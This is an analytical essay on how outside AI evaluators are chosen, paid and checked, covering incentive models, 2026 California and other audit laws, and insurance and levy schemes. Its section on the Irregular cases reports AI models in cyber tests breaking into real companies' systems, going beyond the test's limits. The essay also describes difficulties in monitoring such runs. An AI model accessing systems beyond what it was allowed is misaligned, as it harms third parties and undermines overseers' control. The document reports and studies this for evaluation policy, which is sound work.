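The 1980s models assume that the firm's value is fixed and the evaluator tries to discover it, but an AI developer can adapt its product to the test. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that knows how closely an audit service will follow up each type of harm, and how much random noise it will add to its published figures to protect privacy. The developer puts its safety work where the audit is most likely to expose problems, so the remaining harm is concentrated where the audit is least likely to expose it. The audit service follows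 fixed rules, so the model covers the developer's incentives but not the evaluator's.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates an evaluator that becomes a company and collects fees from the developers whose models it scores. Developers can submit several versions of a model, which inflates the best score. This result is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the case with only two random seeds and removed the usual reporting delay to show the effect at its strongest. But Singh and colleagues, whom the paper cites, documented a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. A developer can therefore get an inflated score even from a single honest evaluator by submitting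 many variants.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators who learn from one another which behaviour benefits them. It finds that regulators' incentives matter, since regulators may be self-interested too. None of these models addresses Millon and Thakor's question of whether evaluators should form a group.

### Later checks on an AI evaluation

Incidents after release are the most obvious later check on an evaluator's care, but they are weak evidence of it and can happen within days or not at all. Suppose serious incidents follow 2% of careful assessments and 4% of skimped ones within a year, and users initially think either kind equally likely. An incident raises the probability that the evaluator skimped from 50% to 67%, while a year without one lowers it only to 49.5%.

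Real incidents are a noisy signal of an evaluator's accuracy, partly because the product changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers update their models, and when their computers are overloaded, they sometimes switch to weaker or compressed versions without telling anyone. Even if the model stays the same, a careful evaluator can miss serious problems, because the model might behave worse than it did in any test. A year without incidents is also ambiguous, since the evaluator may have been right that the model was safe, or may have found a danger that the developer then fixed.

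A second team could repeat an evaluation within days if the developer still offered the same version of the model. It would need the same model, settings and prompts, whereas repeating a test in Gujarat meant returning to the same chimney. Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in method, or even in the timing of queries, can change the results substantially. Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, so two careful teams can reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

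The second team would learn more about the evaluator's care from its records. Transcripts and logs show which attacks the staff tried, how long they persisted and how they scored the answers. Later changes to the model don't affect this evidence. The team couldn't tell from the records whether a more imaginative evaluator would have thought of a better attack, but it could identify an evaluator that ran an old list of attacks and charged for six weeks of research.

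Users would do best to announce such checks in advance. In *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a general model of auditing, the person who relies on an audit can commit to a level of verification before the auditor begins. The auditor works harder when that level is higher, but an unannounced plan to check the files later would not have this effect. When the auditor has more to lose, the auditor responds more strongly to the commitment, so committing to more verification becomes worthwhile.

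Academics and other outsiders can try to replicate the findings once the model is on sale, usually weeks or months after the evaluation. They generally test the public product, whereas the evaluator may have tested an earlier version with fewer safeguards. They also may not know what the evaluator did. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.15 for procedures, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid.

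If many outsiders study the same model, they may eventually reach the right answer whatever the evaluator did. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026), a theory of reports that later reviewers correct in turn, shows why this matters for pay. Suppose a careful evaluator is right 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, and later reviewers always find the truth. The final verdict is then always correct, so it provides no evidence of the evaluator's effort. Whether the evaluator's own report survives does provide evidence, because 90% of careful reports survive and only 60% of careless ones do. A contract that relied on replication should therefore reward evaluators when their own findings stand, rather than whenever the field reaches the right answer.

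Researchers may also discover flaws in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, long after evaluators have used it. Some questions may have wrong answers, or a developer may have trained its model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. Such a discovery can invalidate an evaluator's conclusion, but it reveals more about the benchmark's builders or the developer than about the evaluator's care. The flaw would affect everyone who used the benchmark, so a penalty would punish careful and careless evaluators alike. Users could reasonably blame an evaluator only if it missed a flaw that others had spotted in time.

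### The Irregular cases

In 2026, several developers disclosed accidents that occurred while Irregular was testing their models. Irregular is an outside evaluator that measures how well models can hack before developers release them. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which a model helps a malicious employee reach a company's database. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. The test environment had internet access, and in a small number of runs, models attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

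Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July 2026. OpenAI had just reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents, all connected with Irregular's environment, in which models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts later found a fourth incident, in a test built by the same partner.

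OpenAI and Meta disclosed their own cases in early August. *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* (Hindustan Times) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google did not confirm until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers in late July and regarded all four companies' disclosures as part of one issue.

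The companies described the cause differently. Meta attributed its case to a configuration error by Irregular. OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured test environment, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Constantin, however, reports that OpenAI attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic initially described a misunderstanding with its partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) referred only to a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. Irregular accepted that it had failed to spot the real domain, but said that realistic tests sometimes need internet access. It also promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with clients.

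Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement from what the companies have published. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents and examined only the mistaken domain, although Anthropic had also described other kinds of intrusion. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had offered three explanations for the clash of names. He said they implied a faulty process, an unavoidable limitation, and a domain that appeared after the test was designed, and argued that only one could be the actual cause.

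The basic theory treats a later check as evidence about one party's effort. Here, both the evaluator and the developer might have prevented the accident, which makes penalties harder to design. Suppose that checking the network settings costs an evaluator $20,000 and lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points. A penalty of $1 million would be enough to make the check worthwhile. If the evaluator expects the developer to bear half of any penalty, the total has to be $2 million. The uncertainty is greater still in practice, because courts have not yet fully tested how existing law applies to such cases, as McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*

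The accidents were also hard to detect. Irregular says that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 complete transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. Automatic monitoring is difficult because the models are supposed to be attacking something, so nearly every transcript looks suspicious. The victims were not a reliable source of evidence either, since two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion, according to SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

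These accidents concern how safely Irregular ran its tests. They don't show that its findings about the models were wrong, that it skimped, or that it favoured its clients. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which may have made mistakes more likely, but it doesn't say whether clients insisted on that schedule. The discovery of the accidents shows that AI evaluators can be checked later if somebody keeps the transcripts and has a reason to search them, which in Anthropic's case was an unrelated scandal at a competitor.

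### Whether evaluators fail together

One flawed scenario at one evaluator affected tests for several competing developers. An insurer that covered four developers' models, all tested by Irregular, would have had little protection against this fault, however different the models were. Using four evaluators with separate test environments would have helped. The UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident in its own cyber tests in August, but according to Anthropic, that incident had a different cause because the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

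Evaluators also share other sources of error. Many now use AI models to attack, grade or monitor the system under test. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an auditor may rely on the same family of models as the company it audits, and that models from the same family tend to fail together. It cites findings that models prefer their own outputs and that a panel of AI judges provides far fewer independent votes than it has members. If nine judges make errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores is only as accurate as averaging 1.8 independent ones.

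That paper proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An evaluator with no financial ties to the developer would still get a low grade if it used the developer's own model to judge the answers. An analysis based on the economic theory, which concentrates on money, would miss this problem.

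Shared staff backgrounds may matter too, although the evidence is thin. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at the start of 2026. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the United Kingdom. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. Members of a small community could easily overlook the same dangers, such as attacks in languages that few of them speak. But only three of the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* described the auditors' background, so users can seldom tell whether two evaluators have different experience.

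Adding evaluators can't remove errors that come from the developer. Every evaluator tests the version of the model that the developer provides, through an interface that the developer maintains. In the earlier example, requiring passes from five independent evaluators let through only one unsafe product in 100,000. But if the developer supplies an unrepresentative version 3% of the time, and unsafe models always look safe in that version, about 3% of unsafe models get through, even with 50 evaluators.

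Evaluators with different specialisms and methods, however, are less likely to make the same mistake. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biology, while Transluce emphasises examining the model's internals. The lack of common standards also helps, because evaluators who define dangers differently will miss different ones, although it makes their results harder to compare. Standardisation would make back-checks more informative but would risk raising the correlation between evaluators' errors.

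Specialisation also limits what users can do with several reports. A hospital with one report on deception and another on biological risks has wider coverage but no second opinion on either subject. It also couldn't easily use relative pay, since scores on the two tasks can't be compared. Pooled pay would spread risk better among such specialists, but they would find it harder to judge one another's work. Nobody appears to have measured how strongly AI evaluators' errors correlate, so it is unclear which side of the theory's cut-off between pooled and relative pay they fall on.

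### What evaluators can see and share

Evaluators who pool their pay will skimp on effort unless they can observe one another's effort. Most AI evaluators can't, because their contracts with developers are confidential. According to *Audit Cards*, non-disclosure agreements can obstruct even a review by uninvolved colleagues at the evaluator's own organisation.

Developers have real reasons for this secrecy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Google supported the work, but the workshops behind it included evaluators as well as developers. A second evaluator brought in to check the first one's work would be another organisation that could leak the model.

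Effort is easier to disclose than results. An evaluator could show a peer how many hours its staff worked, how many attacks they ran, which version of the model they tested and who approved the set-up, without revealing whether any attack succeeded. SC Media's commentary proposes a similar record, called a receipt, that would let a client find out later whether a faulty configuration affected its tests. Such records would also let members of a pool notice a colleague who barely tested anything, but they would be much less useful for judging whether the tests were good.

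Evaluators can share information more easily than they can observe each other, because much of their work is reusable. Test environments, scoring software, general types of attack and tools for reading logs need not contain anything confidential. Irregular used one scenario for several developers, presumably because building a realistic company network for each would have cost much more. This reuse provides the saving in Millon and Thakor's second argument for forming a group, but the accidents show that it also carries risks.

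Model weights, training methods, unpublished results and the details of a developer's safeguards are client secrets. Evaluators can't share them without permission, and a competitor could profit from them. Some findings combine a client secret with a reusable technique, such as a new attack that may work on several developers' models. Passing on the technique may reveal the first developer's weakness. The evaluator could wait until the first developer has fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software faults, but the other models would remain exposed in the meantime.

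Wider sharing also makes private test questions more likely to leak to developers. A consortium would therefore have to decide which members could see them, even if no client objected.

Existing groups mostly cooperate less closely than the theory's coalitions do. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025, lets organisations such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce coordinate on standards, but its members perform their evaluations separately, according to Brundage and colleagues. Governments have gone further, with eight countries and the European Commission announcing a joint evaluation of AI agents in July 2025. Teams that run the same test can compare their work directly, and a public institute loses no profit by helping another. Even so, Hurel and colleagues observe that governments and evaluators often discuss their methods without fully sharing them.

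The Irregular cases suggest that information sharing after an accident could also improve. The developers disclosed the same problem at different times over seven weeks, so outsiders initially treated it as a series of separate events. The Record reported that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Other evaluators can learn from the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own accident, which gives the models' names, the number of incidents and the times of detection. Irregular says it plans to publish best practices, and that evaluators and developers should agree in advance how to share transcripts.

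Developers' employees can also inform evaluators, since they may know about problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is correct, staff who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

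### What evaluators stand to lose

AI evaluators are small compared with the harm they are supposed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at roughly 15 to 20 employees and METR at 21 to 50. The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Suppose a private evaluator has 20 staff, spends $5 million a year and keeps six months of spending in reserve. It can lose at most $2.5 million, a quarter of the $10 million penalty needed in the earlier example to get an evaluator to do $200,000 of careful work.

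Very large harms are a problem for the penalty rule only because they are probably also rare. If the same $200,000 of work lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, the evaluator would need to have $200 million at stake. If that catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the work is worth $10 million to society, fifty times its cost, but no threat could induce a 20-person organisation to do it.

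Few developers build frontier models, so an evaluator can't spread its dependence across many clients. If five developers each supply a fifth of its work, losing one means losing 20% of its income and access to that developer's next model. The developer also usually writes or negotiates the contract, while users such as hospitals and insurers have no part in it and often can't read it. The theoretical models in which users choose the best payment scheme therefore describe an arrangement that users would want but can't currently obtain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also notes that researchers who test models without such a contract risk legal threats or losing access.

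The best evaluators have some bargaining power because developers have publicly promised to admit outsiders and only a handful of organisations can do the work. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators already have to choose among possible assessments, and that they consider how risky a system is and how much they would learn. An evaluator with more requests than it can handle can refuse a contract that lets the developer suppress its report. A new evaluator that needs its first client is in a much weaker position, so a rapid increase in the number of evaluators could make it easier for developers to get lenient terms.

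### Mission and reputation in place of contingent pay

Many people in the field would reply that evaluators don't need such penalties. In most of the theory, evaluators do careful work only for money, but staff at METR or Apollo Research may have chosen the job because they want to find dangerous behaviour in AI. Many evaluators are also non-profits, with no shareholders to profit from skimping, and their staff care what other researchers think of them.

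This reply is strong, and the penalty rule can account for it. If careful work costs $200,000 but the staff would give up $150,000 to see it done properly, the penalty only has to deter them from saving the remaining $50,000. If careful work reduces the chance of failure by two percentage points, the required penalty falls from $10 million to $2.5 million, which the evaluator with six months of reserves could only just afford. If the staff value careful work at its full cost, no penalty is needed, and imposing one might only draw them away from work that nobody can measure.

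But a sense of mission doesn't provide more time, staff or access. A non-profit that cares about every model may take on too many assessments and do each one superficially. It may also soften a report if its staff believe that keeping access to a developer will prevent more harm than publishing one critical report would. Non-profit status also doesn't obviously protect against the unintended bias that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in auditors and advisers.

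Users also can't observe an evaluator's motives. A sincere evaluator and one that imitates it may publish similar reports for years, as in the models of reputation. Concern for professional reputation restrains evaluators more when other experts can see what they did, and the low scores in *Audit Cards* suggest that experts often can't. Publishing methods and access conditions would strengthen this restraint without changing anyone's pay.

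### The assumptions compared

The table shows how far each assumption holds for AI evaluators. The last column gives the consequence for applying the theory.

| Assumption in the theory | AI practice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' pay depends on later checks | No known AI evaluator works on such terms | Pooling pay would solve a problem that evaluators do not yet have |
| Later checks reveal how careful the evaluator was | Incidents reveal very little; transcripts and repeat tests reveal more | Contingent pay should rely on records and back-checks, not incidents alone |
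| The product stays as it was during the assessment | Developers update models and can tailor them to tests | A report should apply to a named version |
| One party's effort determines the result | Developers and evaluators set up tests together | Penalties need a written division of responsibility |
| Evaluators' errors are independent | Specialists use different methods, but share AI tools and depend on developers for access | Extra evaluators help less than their number suggests |
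| Members of a group can observe one another's effort | Confidential contracts mostly prevent it | Pooled pay would encourage skimping unless peers could inspect work records |
| Members of a group can share findings | They can share methods but not client secrets | Shared methods are the best argument for a group, but they can also spread mistakes |
| Evaluators can pay a penalty large enough to deter skimping | Most are small, and the worst harms are rare | Penalties alone cannot secure careful work |
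| Users choose the contract | Developers usually negotiate it in private | The theory's best contracts need somebody to impose them |
| Evaluators work carefully only for money | Many are non-profits whose staff want to find dangers | The theory probably overstates skimping, by an unknown amount |

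## Laws and proposals that would change how AI evaluators are selected and paid

Developers have little reason to offer contracts that would make their evaluators stricter, so a government will probably have to require such contracts. In 2026, several American governments passed or proposed rules on AI auditing. How much each rule would help depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who checks its work and what it can lose.

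### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry of them. SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which a state agency designates for its expertise in assessing AI risks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." But under both laws, developers can still choose and pay their auditors.

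The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from taking a job if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit, including a fee from the client, does not by itself count as such an interest. An earlier draft, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also exempted the fee.

The words "reasonable" and "by itself" leave some room for stricter rules. A fee might not qualify if it is far above the market rate or comes from a client that supplies 80% of the auditor's income. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can also add its own independence standards, so it could cap the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client.

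AB 1405 is stricter about other conflicts. Auditors can't review their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the past 12 months. Its rules on future jobs are looser. The earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or negotiating a job with the client during the audit. A tester could apply to the developer the day after the audit ends, and may go easy on the developer during the audit for that reason.

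The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), also allows an independent verification organization (IVO) to accept market-rate pay from the party it assesses, but not pay that depends on the results.

An auditor that breaks the rules in AB 1405 can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the state's attorney general. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell a covered audit in California without registering, so a removed auditor could lose a lot of future business. But the law sets no fine, and the agency must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem. An IVO can lose its designation for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor records.

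These penalties matter only if somebody notices bad work. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate complaints but doesn't require regular inspections. A developer that got the report it wanted is unlikely to complain. The auditor's employees might, and the law protects them from retaliation.

Users may learn very little from either law. The auditor must give the client a report that describes any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, but the client doesn't have to publish it or reveal how many auditors it approached. AB 1405 also covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

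Neither law makes developers buy an audit. SB 813 gives them a mild incentive, since a court may treat an audit as relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The original bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given developers a stronger reason both to buy certificates and to look for a lenient certifier.

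### The governor's order and the recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires it to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027. A legal summary on Mondaq mistakenly gives both dates as the deadline for the registry. The order does not bring forward the ban on unregistered audits.

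It also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on further changes, including placing IVOs inside developers' offices. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that day, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency. Newsom presented the recommendations in Washington two days later.

The proposals go well beyond the September laws. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), the state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would give regulators their unredacted findings. A developer could then no longer keep a bad report from the state, although the public might still not see it.

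According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California should "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep developers willing to work with them. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so paying evaluators from another source would not remove that pressure.

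The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to evaluators, so developers would still pay for their own assessments. A 10% surcharge would add $40,000 to a $400,000 assessment. This would hardly matter if the assessment were compulsory, but it would be odd to tax developers for choosing to be assessed.

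The recommendations have no legal force. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

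### Illinois, Connecticut and the federal government

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A developer can't skip the audit in a year when it expects a bad result. However, Gujarat's factory audits were also compulsory, and they were unreliable as long as the factories hired the auditors. If developers hire their own auditors under the Illinois law, they can replace a strict one after a year.

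AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. The essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs under such schemes. It also says that SB 813 failed, but it was written before the bill was signed and describes an older version that included a liability shield.

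On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions could stop taking part. The publicity might make quitting embarrassing, but it would do less to stop the company from choosing a lenient auditor in the first place.

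| Law or proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays it | Who checks it | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Client | Client | State agency, after a complaint | Registration |
| SB 813 | Client | Client, at market rates | State agency | Designation as an IVO |
| California's recommendations | Possibly the state | Client | State | Licence |
| Connecticut's pilot | Usually the client | Usually the client | State consumer-protection department | State approval |
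| FRONTIER Act | Usually the client | Usually the client | Federal overseers | Licence |

### The case for competing verifiers

The IVO idea draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In her "regulatory markets", the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. The writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar arrangement. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

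Supporters argue that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and if they have to compete, one that invents a faster or more thorough test can win work from the others. These are good reasons to let private organisations do the testing and to avoid writing every test into law.

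It is a weaker argument for letting developers choose among verifiers. A verifier can also win work by being lenient, as Chile's vehicle inspectors seem to have done. Supporters would answer that a lenient verifier risks its licence, but the government must be able to detect the leniency, which is difficult when the harms are rare, and be willing to act on it. If there are only five verifiers and one serves two large developers, revoking its licence could leave both unable to release anything for months.

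Verifiers could instead compete for licences and for a share of the assessments that the state assigns. This would keep most of the benefits of competition and remove the reward for pleasing developers. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on California's recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The proposal to license IVOs is close to her own idea, but the same report also suggests considering state assignment.

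Brundage and colleagues give a detailed plan for frontier AI auditing but do not yet recommend a payment model. Their caution is reasonable because nobody has tested the alternatives on AI developers. Meanwhile, developers will keep choosing and paying many of their evaluators.

### Payment by insurers

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer has its own money at risk when it judges how dangerous a model is. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen made a similar proposal for company accounts in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Under his financial statement insurance, a company would buy cover for its shareholders' losses if its accounts were wrong. The insurer would examine the company, offer a premium, and hire and pay the auditor. The cover would take effect only if the audit was satisfactory.

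For an AI model, the process might work like this, with invented figures:

1. The law requires a developer to have $500 million of liability cover before it releases a model.
2. An insurer pays an evaluator $400,000 to assess the model.
3. The evaluator estimates a 4% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Claims would then average $20 million a year, and the insurer asks for a premium of $24 million to cover them and its costs.
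4. The developer improves its safeguards. A new assessment lowers the estimate to 2%, so average claims fall to $10 million and the premium to $12 million.
5. If the model harms people and a court holds the developer liable, the insurer pays up to $500 million.

If the evaluator had falsely reported 2% at the start, the insurer would have lost an average of $10 million a year because its premiums would have been too low to cover claims. The insurer therefore wants an accurate report, even though the developer wants a favourable one. The evaluator has no reason to please the developer, because the insurer decides whether to hire it again. The insurer orders the assessment, but the developer still pays for it through its premium.

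Insurance also helps with the evaluator's limited liability. In the earlier catastrophe example, $200,000 of careful work lowered the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points, but an evaluator would need $200 million at stake before a penalty could make it do the work. An insurer with $500 million at stake would save $500,000 on average, so it would be willing to pay for the work. The insurer would still need to make sure that the evaluator did the work, perhaps by having its own staff repeat some of the tests.

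Insurers normally set premiums using records of past losses, which hardly exist for frontier models. Suppose insurers have covered five developers for four years without a claim. The chance of that record is 82% if the true risk of a claim is 1% per developer per year, and still 36% if the risk is 5%. But average claims on a $500 million policy would be $5 million a year in the first case and $25 million in the second. Insurers cover satellites and other products with few past losses by relying on engineers' judgement, and they could use AI evaluations in the same way. If they don't trust the evaluations, however, they may charge every developer about the same, so neither careful testing nor a safer model would earn a discount.

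An insurer may also face several large claims at once. Suppose it covers five developers for $500 million each and can pay two full claims. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of a claim each year, the insurer will face three or more claims in the same year about once in 13,000 years. If the claims instead come from a flaw that all five models share, it will face all five together about once in 50 years. The mistake in Irregular's test scenario affected several developers, so shared causes are a realistic concern. Insurers might respond by excluding such events from their policies, which would leave users without cover for the most widespread failures.

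Policy limits weaken an insurer's incentive to pay for assessments that reduce the risk of the worst harms. Suppose a more demanding assessment costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The assessment is worth $10 million to society but only $500,000 to an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million. The insurer wouldn't buy it unless the policy limit were at least $2 billion, and insurers might refuse to sell that much cover.

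The developer would also choose its insurer. Suppose three insurers honestly estimate average claims, and their estimates vary around the true figure of $10 million with a standard deviation of $3 million. The lowest of the three will average about $7.5 million, so a developer that takes the cheapest policy tends to get an insurer that has underestimated the risk. This is another form of shopping for a lenient evaluator, but an insurer that is too generous loses its own money, whereas a rating agency mostly lost other people's. Even so, an insurance manager whose bonus depends on this year's premiums may not worry much about claims in five years' time.

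An insurer also cares about liability rather than harm, because it pays nothing if nobody can trace an injury to the model. It may want to keep a worrying report secret in case victims' lawyers use it. Ronen's plan partly deals with secrecy by making the premium and the amount of cover public. A hospital could see that one developer pays 2.4 cents for each dollar of cover and another pays 4.8 cents, and would learn more from this than from two identical certificates. Insurance therefore looks most useful for moderate harms that are fairly common and easy to trace. For catastrophes, it would have to be combined with some other arrangement.

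### A levy with central assignment

Under a levy, developers pay into a common fund, and a public body uses the money to hire evaluators and assign them to developers. If 20 assessments a year cost $400,000 each, five back-checks cost $200,000 each and administration costs $1 million, the fund needs $10 million a year. A levy of 0.01% would raise that from developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. Because the levy depends on revenue, a developer can't lower it by complaining about a strict evaluator or by submitting fewer models.

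This is close to the reform that worked in Gujarat, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for insurance. The public body would need to keep the back-checks, which Gujarat's government left out.

AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had auditors. If only two organisations can test for biological risks, a developer has an even chance of getting the one it prefers, and both may want other work from it. The scheme would need to bar evaluators from such work for a year or two. Developers could also have a good reason to reject an evaluator, such as poor protection against theft. The public body could allow objections on security grounds but decide for itself whether they are justified.

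An assignment could last three years, to give the evaluator time to learn a developer's systems, as long as the developer had no say in choosing the next evaluator. The public body could also give more work to evaluators whose findings held up under back-checks, so that they would still have a reason to develop better tests.

Central assignment does not by itself give evaluators access to unreleased models and internal records. Unless the law requires that access, developers can reward sympathetic evaluators by showing them more. Developers might also lobby over who gets onto the approved list, and a list of lenient evaluators would undermine even random assignment.

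### Payment by a regulator

A regulator could instead choose each evaluator and pay it with tax money. The regulator would decide what it wanted to know, invite bids, and receive the report directly. If it acted like the planner in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, it would get the most accurate reports and would also pay for assessments that mostly benefit people who will never buy the AI model.

Real regulators may also have reasons to prefer certain findings. A regulator that approved a model last year may not welcome evidence that the approval was a mistake. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may prefer reassuring reports, and one that dislikes a particular company may prefer alarming ones. An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from the regulator has reason to please it, just as an evaluator paid by a developer has reason to please the developer. It would help to publish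 each report when the regulator receives it, leaving out details that would assist attackers.

Tight budgets could lead evaluators to skimp again. If a regulator has $4 million for 20 assessments that cost $400,000 each to do properly, it can fully fund ten or underfund all 20, and an official may find it easier to defend the larger number in public. A regulator that always accepts the lowest bid makes the same mistake. Developers can also lobby politicians to cut the regulator's budget, though a levy fixed in law is harder to cut quietly.

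### Fees linked to accuracy

Any of these payers could hold back part of the fee until a later check. California's law, SB 813, may make some versions of this illegal for IVOs because it forbids pay that depends on the results of an assessment. For example, a contract might break this rule if the evaluator forfeits $100,000 when a certificate proves wrong but nothing when it refuses to certify a model, because its pay would then depend partly on whether it passes the model.

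A contract that bases payment on a comparison of measurements would be easier to defend. The evaluator could report the share of attacks that succeeded, and a second team could repeat the test on the same version of the model. The evaluator would get the $100,000 if the two figures were close, whether they were high or low. The state agency could state in its criteria for IVOs that such a contract is legal. The requirement to charge market rates probably does rule out a contract like the earlier $10 million bonus for $200,000 of work.

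The test would need enough attempts for a fair comparison. Suppose the true success rate of attacks is 6%. If two careful teams each make 100 independent attempts, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, so an honest evaluator could easily report 3% when the second team finds 7%. With 1,000 attempts each, it falls to 1.1 points. Automated attacks are often cheap enough to run 1,000 times, but a month of work by a human expert is too expensive to repeat that often.

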